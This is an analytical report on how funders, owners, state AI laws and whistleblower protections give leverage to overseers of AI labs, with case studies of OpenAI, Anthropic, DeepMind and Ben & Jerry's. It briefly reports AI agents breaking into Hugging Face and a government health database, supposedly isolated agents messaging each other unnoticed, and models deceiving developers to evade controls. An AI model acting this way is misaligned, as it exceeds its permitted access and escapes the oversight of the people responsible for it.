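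OpenAI's leaders could not meet this condition alone. The nonprofit's board had to approve the restructuring, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California had to refrain from suing to stop it. If any of these overseers refused, OpenAI could lose $20 billion, and its leaders could show them the contract to prove it. This strengthened the leaders' bargaining position, much as the bet does for the house buyer in Schelling's example, even if SoftBank insisted on the condition for its own reasons.

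The pressure this created depends on the cost of replacing the $20 billion. If other funding had cost 10% more, refusing would have cost OpenAI $2 billion, which a director who valued the old structure highly might have accepted. But a condition is much harder to avoid when every funder shares it than when only one wants it, however large that funder is. OpenAI had told California's attorney general that many investors would not put money into the old structure at all. If that was true, OpenAI could not have escaped the condition by going to someone else.

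A funding deadline can weaken overseers inside a lab while strengthening those outside it. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit might reasonably have thought that losing SoftBank's money would harm the mission, but the attorneys general would have lost nothing themselves if SoftBank had paid less. As the December deadline approached, OpenAI's leaders had more reason to settle with the attorneys general, which may have helped the two officials win their concessions.

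The restructuring closed in late October, about two months before the deadline, and SoftBank paid the rest of its share in December. It paid even though the nonprofit had kept control of the company, so the payment cannot have depended on ending that control. Overseers who face such a deadline need to see the contract, because leaders have a reason to exaggerate what the funder requires.

### Anthropic's cash and its suppliers

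Before its share sale in November 2026, Anthropic could also draw on money that came with conditions. Google had offered it another $20 billion if it met certain terms, and the chipmaker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of its shares as Anthropic received and used AMD's chips. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Google bought about $10 billion of shares in the sale and AMD bought $2.5 billion, and that each purchase reduced what the buyer still had to provide. Anthropic therefore received about $12.5 billion in cash without waiting to meet the conditions.

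Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and the private sale alongside it. It has promised to pay about $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September, mostly for computing power. The new cash could cover those payments and leave $46 billion, before counting any revenue. Google therefore has very little leverage for now from the $10 billion it has yet to provide. If Google withheld the money, Anthropic could do without it or sell more shares at a time of its choosing, perhaps at a 5% discount that would cost it $0.5 billion.

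This may not last. Anthropic's long-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly eight times what it kept from the sale, and it will have to earn or raise most of the difference. If revenue disappoints, investors as a group could again demand changes, although no single investor would have much power while others were willing to buy the shares.

Suppliers of computing power have kept more of their leverage. Of the seven companies that bought shares privately, five sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their non-voting shares do not, for example if Anthropic fails to pay its rent. Zinner finds no evidence that they have used these rights to pressure the company. Cash would not protect Anthropic if SpaceX used its right to cancel and nobody else had enough spare capacity to sell.

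The effect on Anthropic's own overseers is mixed. Leaders of a company with this much cash can't easily argue that a three-month delay would ruin it, so directors can insist on further tests with less fear for its survival. But the cash also lets the leaders wait longer while the directors hold back a release.

### Paying for safety

A funder could release money or computing power only when a lab met a safety milestone. None of the deals described here is known to have included such a clause. SoftBank's condition concerned OpenAI's corporate structure, and AMD's concerned chips. The terms of Google's offer are less clear, and SpaceX's supposed kill-switch clause is unconfirmed. Open Philanthropy gained a role in overseeing safety through its grant to OpenAI, but the money was for general support.

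Any such clause would need somebody to judge whether the lab had met the milestone. A lab that judged its own work could make the results look better than they were, as in Cornelli and Yosha's model. A funder acting as judge could call a safe model unsafe, then offer to pay in return for cheaper shares. An outside judge would be better, and companies will sometimes accept one on a difficult technical question. Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel would check any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI. A contract could also follow the logic of convertible investments and give the funder extra shares if the lab reported that a model was safe and the judge later found serious problems that the lab had known about.

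The funder would also have to be willing to stop paying, and the funders with the most leverage have good reasons not to. Google owned 13.4% of Anthropic's shares after the sale. A safety delay that reduced Anthropic's value by $20 billion would cost Google about $2.7 billion, and Google might also sell less computing capacity. Anthropic's leaders would know this and could reasonably doubt that Google would stop paying. A charitable foundation would be more likely to stop, but a lab could replace its money more easily.

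The funder could make the threat more credible by paying the money to a third party that could release it only with the panel's approval. This would prevent the funder from giving in at the last moment, but it would also prevent the funder from correcting the panel's mistakes, and the funder might decline to sign such a contract.

Rival funders are a harder problem, because a lab can avoid one funder's safety tests by taking money from another. Suppose the tests would delay a launch and cost the lab $1 billion. If replacing a $10 billion instalment costs an extra 5%, or $0.5 billion, the lab saves $0.5 billion by skipping the tests and changing funder. If most large funders required the same tests, the extra cost of finding one that didn't might rise to 20%, or $2 billion, and the lab would do better to run them. The requirement that OpenAI restructure was hard to avoid in this way because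 many investors wanted it. But they wanted it because it would make them money, and few investors have a similar reason to want safety tests.

There are fewer suppliers of advanced chips and data centres than investors, and a lab needs much longer to replace them, so they could enforce a safety condition more effectively. Some of them, such as Google and SpaceX, compete with the lab and might be tempted to find safety problems when doing so would benefit them. Independent judgment would therefore matter even more with them than with ordinary investors.

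A funder who does stop can't be sure what the lab will cut. Leaders who are short of money or chips may take resources from safety research to protect the next product. A contract could prevent this by reserving computing power for safety work, but the reserved amount has to grow with the lab's total. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its work on controlling very capable AI. If a lab's computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, roughly the rate at which the largest training runs were then growing, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of its total four years later.

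## Independent boards after a sale: DeepMind and Ben and Jerry's

An investor who pays in stages keeps some leverage until the last payment, but founders who sell a whole company have most of theirs before they sign, while they can still refuse. At that point they can demand an independent board or a protected mission. Once the buyer owns the company, they need a way to enforce its promises.

A careful contract may not be enough. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that no contract can cover every situation, and that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. Hart and John Moore added in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) that an owner can stop other people from using the asset. Researchers whose employer owns their code and computers can take little more than their skills when they leave.

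Sellers are therefore exposed to hold-up, as founders are when only one investor can fund their next stage. Suppose that buying a company is worth 60 to the buyer and that the founders' safeguards would cost it 20. The buyer will agree to the safeguards to get the company, but once it owns the company, it can save 20 by ignoring them. If losing a lawsuit would cost it 50, it will keep its promise only if it thinks the chance that somebody will sue and win is more than 40%. If nobody has the right to sue, a clearly worded promise is no safer than a vague one.

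### DeepMind's bargain with Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the AI lab DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. According to the magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of the sale, under which DeepMind would operate separately from Google. Facebook had also held talks about buying the lab, so the founders could be demanding.

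DeepMind's founders obtained a written agreement that would put any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built under the control of an ethics board. The companies did not publish the agreement or name the board's members. Google conceded a lot on paper but gave up little in the meantime, because the technology did not exist. The two sides could also later disagree about whether DeepMind had built it.

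DeepMind's managers spent years asking for more independence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Google's parent, Alphabet, called off the negotiations in late April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work.

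Delay suited Google because it still owned DeepMind while the talks went on. To pressure Google, the founders needed a believable threat to leave and someone to fund a new lab. They did not publicly name a backer during the talks. A private promise of funding could have helped them only if Google knew about it and took it seriously.

Money would also have replaced only part of what DeepMind's founders stood to lose, because Google owned the lab's code, models and name, and supplied its computers. A new backer would have had no licence to DeepMind's technology and no control of its computers, whereas Microsoft had both at OpenAI when it offered to hire OpenAI's staff.

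The founders' later careers are some evidence of how good their alternatives were. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and raised $1.3 billion the next year for a new company, Inflection AI. So at least one founder could eventually finance a lab, although investors were much keener on AI after the launch of ChatGPT than during the talks. Hassabis stayed on as DeepMind's chief executive for five years after the talks failed. He seems to have preferred running DeepMind inside Google to anything he could have built outside it. If Google had guessed this, the outside-option principle predicts that a threat to leave would have won him nothing.

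DeepMind kept some independence in practice, but how much is in dispute. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). Staff told Fortune (2026) that work had been moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and an engineer said the company had slowly shifted reporting lines away from Hassabis. Google denied that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs it. Even if Google is right, DeepMind's autonomy appears to depend on Google's goodwill.

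Individual researchers have a better outside option than the lab does. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, recently left for Anthropic with two other veterans of that project. Such departures can hurt Google, but people who leave one at a time cannot negotiate a new structure for those who stay.

### What Ben & Jerry's obtained in writing

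The founders of Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice-cream maker, sold from a weaker position and got a much more detailed contract. The company was publicly traded, and shareholders were pressing for a sale. In April 2000 Unilever offered $326 million, or $43.60 a share, nearly 25% above the market price. Neither Ben Cohen nor Jerry Greenfield favoured the deal, according to The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000).

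Unilever nevertheless had a reason to be generous about governance. Ben & Jerry's independent directors and charitable foundation, who have since sued, say that Unilever asked its lawyers for a structure that would set its bid apart. This allegation appears in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which gives only their side of the dispute.

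The merger agreement, an exhibit to a court filing by Cohen (2022), *Declaration of Ben Cohen*, created a board of 11. Seven were independent directors who nominated their own successors every year, and Unilever had to elect their nominees. Unilever could remove one of the seven only if most of them asked it to in writing. Of the other four directors, Unilever chose one, a separate company called Meadowbrook Lane chose two, and the fourth was the chief executive.

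This board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the essential integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing a recipe standard, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if most directors reasonably thought the step would damage that integrity. The company also had to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity, with increases for inflation and sales, and the board decided who received it.

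These powers seem to have worked for about 20 years. According to the directors, the board prevented the closure of a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that ruled out genetically modified ones. The Foundation received more than $68 million over 24 years.

But the agreement also left Unilever several ways to put pressure on the board:

- Unilever appointed and dismissed the chief executive, and only had to consult a committee of directors in good faith first.
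- It had the last word on the annual business plan.
- After ten years, the charitable payments could stop if the Foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever.
- Every director had to follow Unilever's code of conduct.

Everything that the agreement did not assign to the board stayed with Unilever, much as Grossman and Hart would have expected.

### The Israeli business and the 2022 lawsuit

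In 2021 the independent directors decided to stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank, and the company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The directors say Unilever supported them at first, but *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that they acted over Unilever's objections.

In June 2022, Unilever sold the Israeli business to the licensee without the board's consent. The directors sued within days, in their own name and the company's, and asked for an injunction to block the transfer. Judge Andrew Carter refused in August because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm.

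The directors lost most of their leverage when the court refused an injunction, which would have given them an inside option. The licensee could go on selling ice cream in the settlements while the case continued, so Unilever had little reason to hurry.

The two sides settled that December. Unilever made a fresh promise to respect the board's authority over the social mission. It also agreed to pay $5 million to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers. But the directors lost on the decision that started the dispute, because the licensee kept the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories it controls.

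The board's long run of success before 2021 may have depended on how little it asked for. Keeping a factory open or paying for better ingredients cost Unilever less than a public breach of contract would have, but the Israeli decision cost it more. Unilever's outside option was to break the contract and face a lawsuit, which became relevant only when the board's demands were expensive enough.

### The chief executive, the chair and the second lawsuit

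The independent directors sued again in November 2024, saying Unilever was silencing the company. They allege that Unilever threatened to dismantle the board and sue its members personally when they proposed a statement in December 2023 calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. They also say Unilever blocked a post for Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 because it mentioned him. Unilever denies censoring the company.

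The next fight was over the chief executive, David Stever, who had worked at Ben and Jerry's for more than 30 years. The directors say that Peter ter Kulve, the head of Unilever's ice-cream business, told Stever in February 2024, "You need to fix your board," and added that he would otherwise get rid of the directors or fire Stever. In March 2025 Unilever told the board it intended to replace Stever and gave it four days to respond. Unilever says he resigned voluntarily.

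If the directors are right, Unilever, which was barred from removing them, made the chief executive's job depend on restraining them instead. A chief executive in that position has good reason to tell directors as little as possible, which would leave them with formal authority but little information.

Unilever then ordered the first audit of the Foundation in 24 years and withheld most of a year's funding until the audit was finished. The directors say the audit found no wrongdoing, though Unilever has not shown them the report. They also allege that Unilever offered Mittal a prominent post at a well-funded new nonprofit if she resigned and the directors dropped their lawsuit, and said it would publicise accusations against her if she refused.

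In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, with ter Kulve as chief executive. Within about ten days, Magnum adopted new rules on who could serve on the Ben & Jerry's board, including a retroactive nine-year term limit and a requirement that directors sign a new code of conduct. By late January, six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever, as Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported. Three of the six, including Mittal, left because of the term limit.

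Magnum told VermontBiz that the changes were in line with the merger agreement and normal corporate governance, and promised a "refreshed" board with an independent majority (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). The former directors reply that the agreement contains no term limit, and that declaring directors ineligible is the same as removing them. They also say Magnum plans to appoint the new independent directors itself, in which case those directors would owe their seats to the company they are meant to restrain.

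### Who can sue the owner

In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the lawsuit and part of an eighth. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that he did so because the merger agreement's "plain meaning" did not let the independent directors or the Foundation sue on the company's behalf. The dismissed claims were mainly about how Ben & Jerry's operates. Two claims over missed payments survived, and the directors can still challenge the new rules on eligibility. Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

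The ruling exposed a weakness that had been in the contract since 2000. The contract was between Ben & Jerry's and a Unilever subsidiary, and after the sale Unilever owned both. The directors had argued that if only the owner or its chosen chief executive could sue for Ben & Jerry's, the board's rights would depend on Unilever suing itself. This is a serious practical objection, but it did not persuade the judge to infer a right that he could not find in the contract.

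The sellers apparently foresaw the danger. Food Online (2000) reported at the time of the sale that two board members would be able to sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. These may have been the two directors chosen by Meadowbrook Lane rather than any of the seven independent ones. If so, the sellers did not give the power to sue to the people who later needed it.

The dispute continued into the autumn. Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation in San Francisco. In September, Magnum accused her of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" as chair (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). The Foundation had warned in July that it might have to stop operating without its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing money (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk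 unless funding restored*, 2026).

### Four protections compared

The two companies' protections differed in ways that matter for any overseer whose lab has a powerful owner.

| Protection | DeepMind | Ben & Jerry's | What it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written right | An unpublished agreement about future general AI | Detailed powers over mission, brand and charity | Real control at Ben & Jerry's for about 20 years |
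| Standing to sue | None known | Disputed, and mostly rejected in 2026 | Publicity, and a settlement in 2022 |
| Independent budget | None | A formula for charitable payments, which the owner made | Grants, until the owner held money back |
| Power over the board's membership | Mostly Google executives on the ethics board by 2021 | Independent directors chose their successors until December 2025 | Real control, until the owner changed the eligibility rules |

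Choosing its own successors was the Ben & Jerry's board's most useful power, because it kept people on the board who were willing to use the other powers. But that power was only as secure as the rules on who could serve, and Magnum, the owner, rewrote those rules. Google never needed to make such a change to a DeepMind board if its own executives already held most of the seats.

A budget would have been more useful if the directors had already held the money. The owner could suspend the charitable payments, which made them closer to staged funding controlled by the owner. The Foundation's money was also for grants, so it did not give the board its own fund for investigating what managers were doing.

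The lawsuit began in November 2024, but Castel didn't decide which claims could go ahead until August 2026, and by then the directors had lost their seats. An AI lab might release several generations of models in 21 months. A right to sue is therefore a poor defence against a dangerous release unless the overseers have a realistic chance of getting a quick injunction.

The directors could create publicity without anyone's permission. Greenfield quit the company in protest over its treatment. Cohen has campaigned against Magnum and told The Straits Times that it was in the "process of destroying" the brand's future (*Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum*, 2026). Such publicity could hurt a company whose customers buy partly because of its politics, though Magnum says the brand is thriving. DeepMind's managers negotiated in private, so they had no public support to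 draw on when Google ended the talks.

### The owner's case

Owners can reasonably complain that directors on boards like this one bear none of the costs they impose on the parent company. Suppose a boycott is worth $10 million to the directors' mission and costs the parent company $500 million. The directors will go ahead with it, though they wouldn't if they had to bear even 5% of the cost, or $25 million.

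Unilever's losses after the 2021 decision make the complaint more than theoretical. Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, reducing its value by $20 billion to $26 billion, and that American states sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings. Fried and Reiter cite the episode as one in which directors harmed both investors and their own cause, because the Israeli licensee ended up with permanent rights.

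The Ben & Jerry's boycott can't account for all of that fall. Unilever warned investors about rising costs that same week, and investors disliked its bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer-health business in January 2022. The states' sales are better evidence of the boycott's effect, because the states were responding directly to it. Even a small part of $20 billion would be a large loss from a decision by the board of a company for which Unilever paid $326 million.

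However, Unilever accepted this risk to win the company. Its chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said that the board would be permanent and that it "isn't like Unilever can run out the clock". For the next two decades, Unilever owned a brand whose appeal came partly from taking stands that a cautious parent company would have avoided. If an owner keeps such a promise only while it is convenient, the founders have not received what they bargained for.

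Google's case was stronger in one respect, because it refused DeepMind's request rather than agreeing and later breaking its word. It had paid $600 million for the lab and supplied the computers. A legally independent DeepMind might have kept Google from using research Google had paid for, and Alphabet's shareholders could fairly have asked what they were getting in return. The founders' best chance to make Google accept that risk had come in 2013, before it owned the lab.

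## State AI laws and protected reports by staff

A safety researcher in California who thinks an AI lab is breaking its own rules can report it to the attorney general, and since January 2026 a state law has barred the lab from punishing her for doing so. She needs no contract to do this, unlike the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who lost most of their lawsuit because theirs did not let them sue on the company's behalf. New York and Illinois have passed similar AI laws, though New York's has no section on whistleblowers.

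State laws that protect staff who report their lab can give them an alternative to giving in. Suppose a researcher wants tests that her managers plan to skip. She values getting the tests at 70 and giving in at 30. If she expects to lose her job for reporting the lab, she values reporting at only 20, and her managers can ignore a threat to report. If legal protection raises that value to 45, she would rather report than give in.

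An employee's report must also cost the lab enough to deter its managers from skipping tests. If skipping the tests saves $20 million and a report brings a 50% chance of a $1 million fine, the lab still saves money by skipping them. If the report also brings a 5% chance of lawsuits and investigations costing $1 billion, it costs the lab another $50 million on average, so running the tests is less expensive.

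### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, puts most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, reviews its safeguards before release, and manages the dangers of models that only its own staff use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

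SB 53 requires a company to comply with whatever framework it has published and bars it from making materially false statements about its compliance, but the law sets no minimum level of safety. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copy much of this word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

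| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the lab has reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after the lab has reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
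| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Only the state's attorney general can seek these penalties.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models are not known to have injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI's duty to report may have depended on whether the models' behaviour counted as deception. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators had narrowed some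 categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

California also has no routine way to check whether a lab is following its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Illinois's auditors will be able to read the unredacted documents. The lab chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. An auditor who wants next year's contract will still have some reason to be lenient.

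### Whom the laws protect

SB 53 protects reports by employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager.

If the lab retaliates, the employee can ask a court for a temporary order against it. Under SB 53, she has to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, whereas the Ben & Jerry's directors failed to get an injunction because they couldn't show irreparable harm. Once she proves that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

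This section doesn't cover a product engineer who happens to find a falsified test result, although an older California law protects employees in general who report violations. The legislature dropped contractors from the bill. Outside directors and trustees aren't employees either, so the section doesn't cover members of OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trustees. Like any member of the public, they can still report a critical incident to California's Office of Emergency Services.

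SB 53 may help these overseers more by giving them information. Large labs must let safety staff report concerns anonymously within the company, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that officers and directors accused in a report do not receive it. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter is entitled to the safety information that goes to the company's board, so a researcher's anonymous report should reach the safety committee even if managers don't want it to.

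A report by staff might reach directors too late. Not For Private Gain recounts that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents were exchanging messages, about two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. The team didn't understand the significance, so it might not have filed a report at all. Even if it had, the law would have allowed the company three months to pass the report on to directors.

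### Attempts to override the states

The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws by threatening Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding in an executive order. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act anyway, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

Congress could override some state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a proposal that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The proposal would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states, for three years, from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft in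 September would also override state laws, but Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would let the federal government stop a model's release. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December.

A federal law that overrode state AI laws wouldn't necessarily weaken overseers. A federal agency that could block a model would give them much stronger backing than a state that can fine its developer $1 million. The House draft would be worse for overseers if it suspended Illinois's audits without replacing them. In the meantime, a lab's leaders may take a threat to report them to a state less seriously if they expect Congress to override the state's law before the state can act.

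### What a report can cost a lab

A first fine under the RAISE Act can be up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which the law begins to apply. A lab with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes.

New York's maximum penalties were originally ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California also lowered its maximum from $10 million. Seven violations in New York would cost a lab at most $19 million, and it might earn more than that by launching a major model one week earlier.

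On 12 November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's general law on unfair competition. They want the companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on news reports of AI agents that got into an Australian government health database and gave Philadelphia's police a false tip. The groups may well lose, but an order to stop building models would hurt a lab far more than any fine under the three AI laws.

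A disclosure can also lead another authority to investigate. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it doesn't need an AI law. Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly and could force it to change how it designs its models.

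Customers and investors might react too. If the lab with $50 billion in revenue lost 1% of its sales, it would lose $500 million a year. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price would erase $15 billion in value, or 15,000 times the maximum first fine. But investors don't seem easily scared off. Anthropic's shares began trading a week after the advocacy groups sued, when the FTC inquiry was already public, and the company still sold them at a higher price than it had first proposed.

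Much of this harm depends on the public finding out. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a confidential report could lead to an official investigation without alarming customers. An employee who wants to put the most pressure on a lab may do better to speak publicly, but SB 53's whistleblower section doesn't protect employees who go to the press.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

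In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI was requiring departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April because he lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. According to Kevin Roose of The New York Times, his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

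The agreements made a worried employee's threat to resign and speak out less credible. Suppose a researcher's managers refuse to run a test, and she values staying at 60, leaving quietly at 70, and leaving and explaining why at 80. She will resign and speak, and her managers should expect her to. If speaking would also cost her equity worth 50, the value of that option falls to 30, and she will leave quietly. The lab then loses a researcher but avoids the publicity, and outsiders can't tell whether she had any complaint. The employees who threatened to join Microsoft together in 2023 expected it to match their unvested shares, but nobody had offered to replace the equity of an employee who spoke out alone.

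OpenAI dropped the threat within days of the Vox story. Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Piper then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. It also released former staff from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

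SB 53 now bars a lab from using a contract to stop its safety staff from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general. But an agreement that allowed such reports and banned newspaper interviews might still comply with SB 53, even if it broke some other law. Former OpenAI employees who criticise the company in public therefore depend largely on its promise not to touch their equity.

### Whether protection and rewards produce more reports

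The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors or the federal securities regulator did. In health care, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries.

Dyck and colleagues attribute much of this difference to money. Under the False Claims Act, people who reveal fraud against the US government can receive a share of what it recovers, and the government pays for a lot of health care. But the comparison isn't an experiment, and employees may find health-care fraud easier to recognise. The researchers also found that 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed. Many people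 would want more than a promise of legal protection before taking that risk.

Rewards don't always increase reporting. For *The Incentives Matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel presented more than 2,000 employees with hypothetical cases of misconduct and varied the legal incentives to report it. In some cases, offering money made people less willing to report. Safety researchers who see reporting as a moral duty might react the same way. However, *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo, found in a laboratory experiment that rewards substantially increased reporting and did little to weaken people's other motives.

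Protection can also encourage false reports. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), an experiment in which subjects played employers, employees and prosecutors. When employees needed only to believe that something was wrong to be protected, they made more truthful reports but also more false ones, and prosecutors had less reason to investigate. Requiring evidence reduced the problem. California and Illinois require "reasonable cause to believe", a standard between the two. A stricter test would be risky at an AI lab, where an employee may see a warning sign long before anyone can prove that a model is dangerous.

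None of the three state laws offers a reward, and a share of their fines would be small. The federal securities regulator pays whistleblowers up to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases. At 30%, a whistleblower would receive $300,000 from a $1 million fine, less than a fifth of what Kokotajlo's equity was worth.

### Penalties for promising too much

Since these laws penalise a lab for breaking its framework, they may encourage it to promise less. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain compared it with the company's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and found the new framework narrower.

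The older framework requires OpenAI to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research. It also makes an internal safety group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are enough. The newer framework contains neither commitment and makes outside evaluation optional. It mostly covers models that OpenAI releases, while the older one also covers models used inside the company, where the agents that broke into Hugging Face were used.

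The timing fits the idea that OpenAI wanted to limit its liability. Critics had claimed that OpenAI broke California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 without following the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI later rated its Astra model as having critical hacking ability before it had written the safeguards that the older framework requires for such a model. A narrower framework for legal purposes may have reduced its legal risk.

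But a fine too small to make a lab keep its promises also gives the lab little reason to weaken them. If OpenAI was trying to protect itself, it was probably more worried about the lawsuits and bad publicity that could follow a violation than about the fine. Or it may simply have wanted one document that met both the European and Californian requirements. It did not abandon the older framework, since it paused some training and testing when Astra approached the critical level.

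SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. California could seek a penalty if OpenAI told the public that it followed its older Preparedness Framework while knowingly ignoring it.

A weaker promise can also be worth more if the lab is more likely to keep it. Suppose a strict framework would be worth 100 to the public if the lab followed it, but without a legal penalty the lab follows it only half the time, so it is worth 50 on average. If a law with a penalty leads the lab to adopt a narrower framework worth 60 and follow it 90% of the time, the public gets 54, a slight improvement. If the narrower framework is worth only 50, the public gets 45 and would have been better off without the law.

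Illinois's audits could make this problem worse, because labs can pass an audit most easily when their commitments are vague. New York's law may help a little, because it requires labs to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk and lets the office that administers it write further rules. A legal minimum for what a framework must contain would help more.

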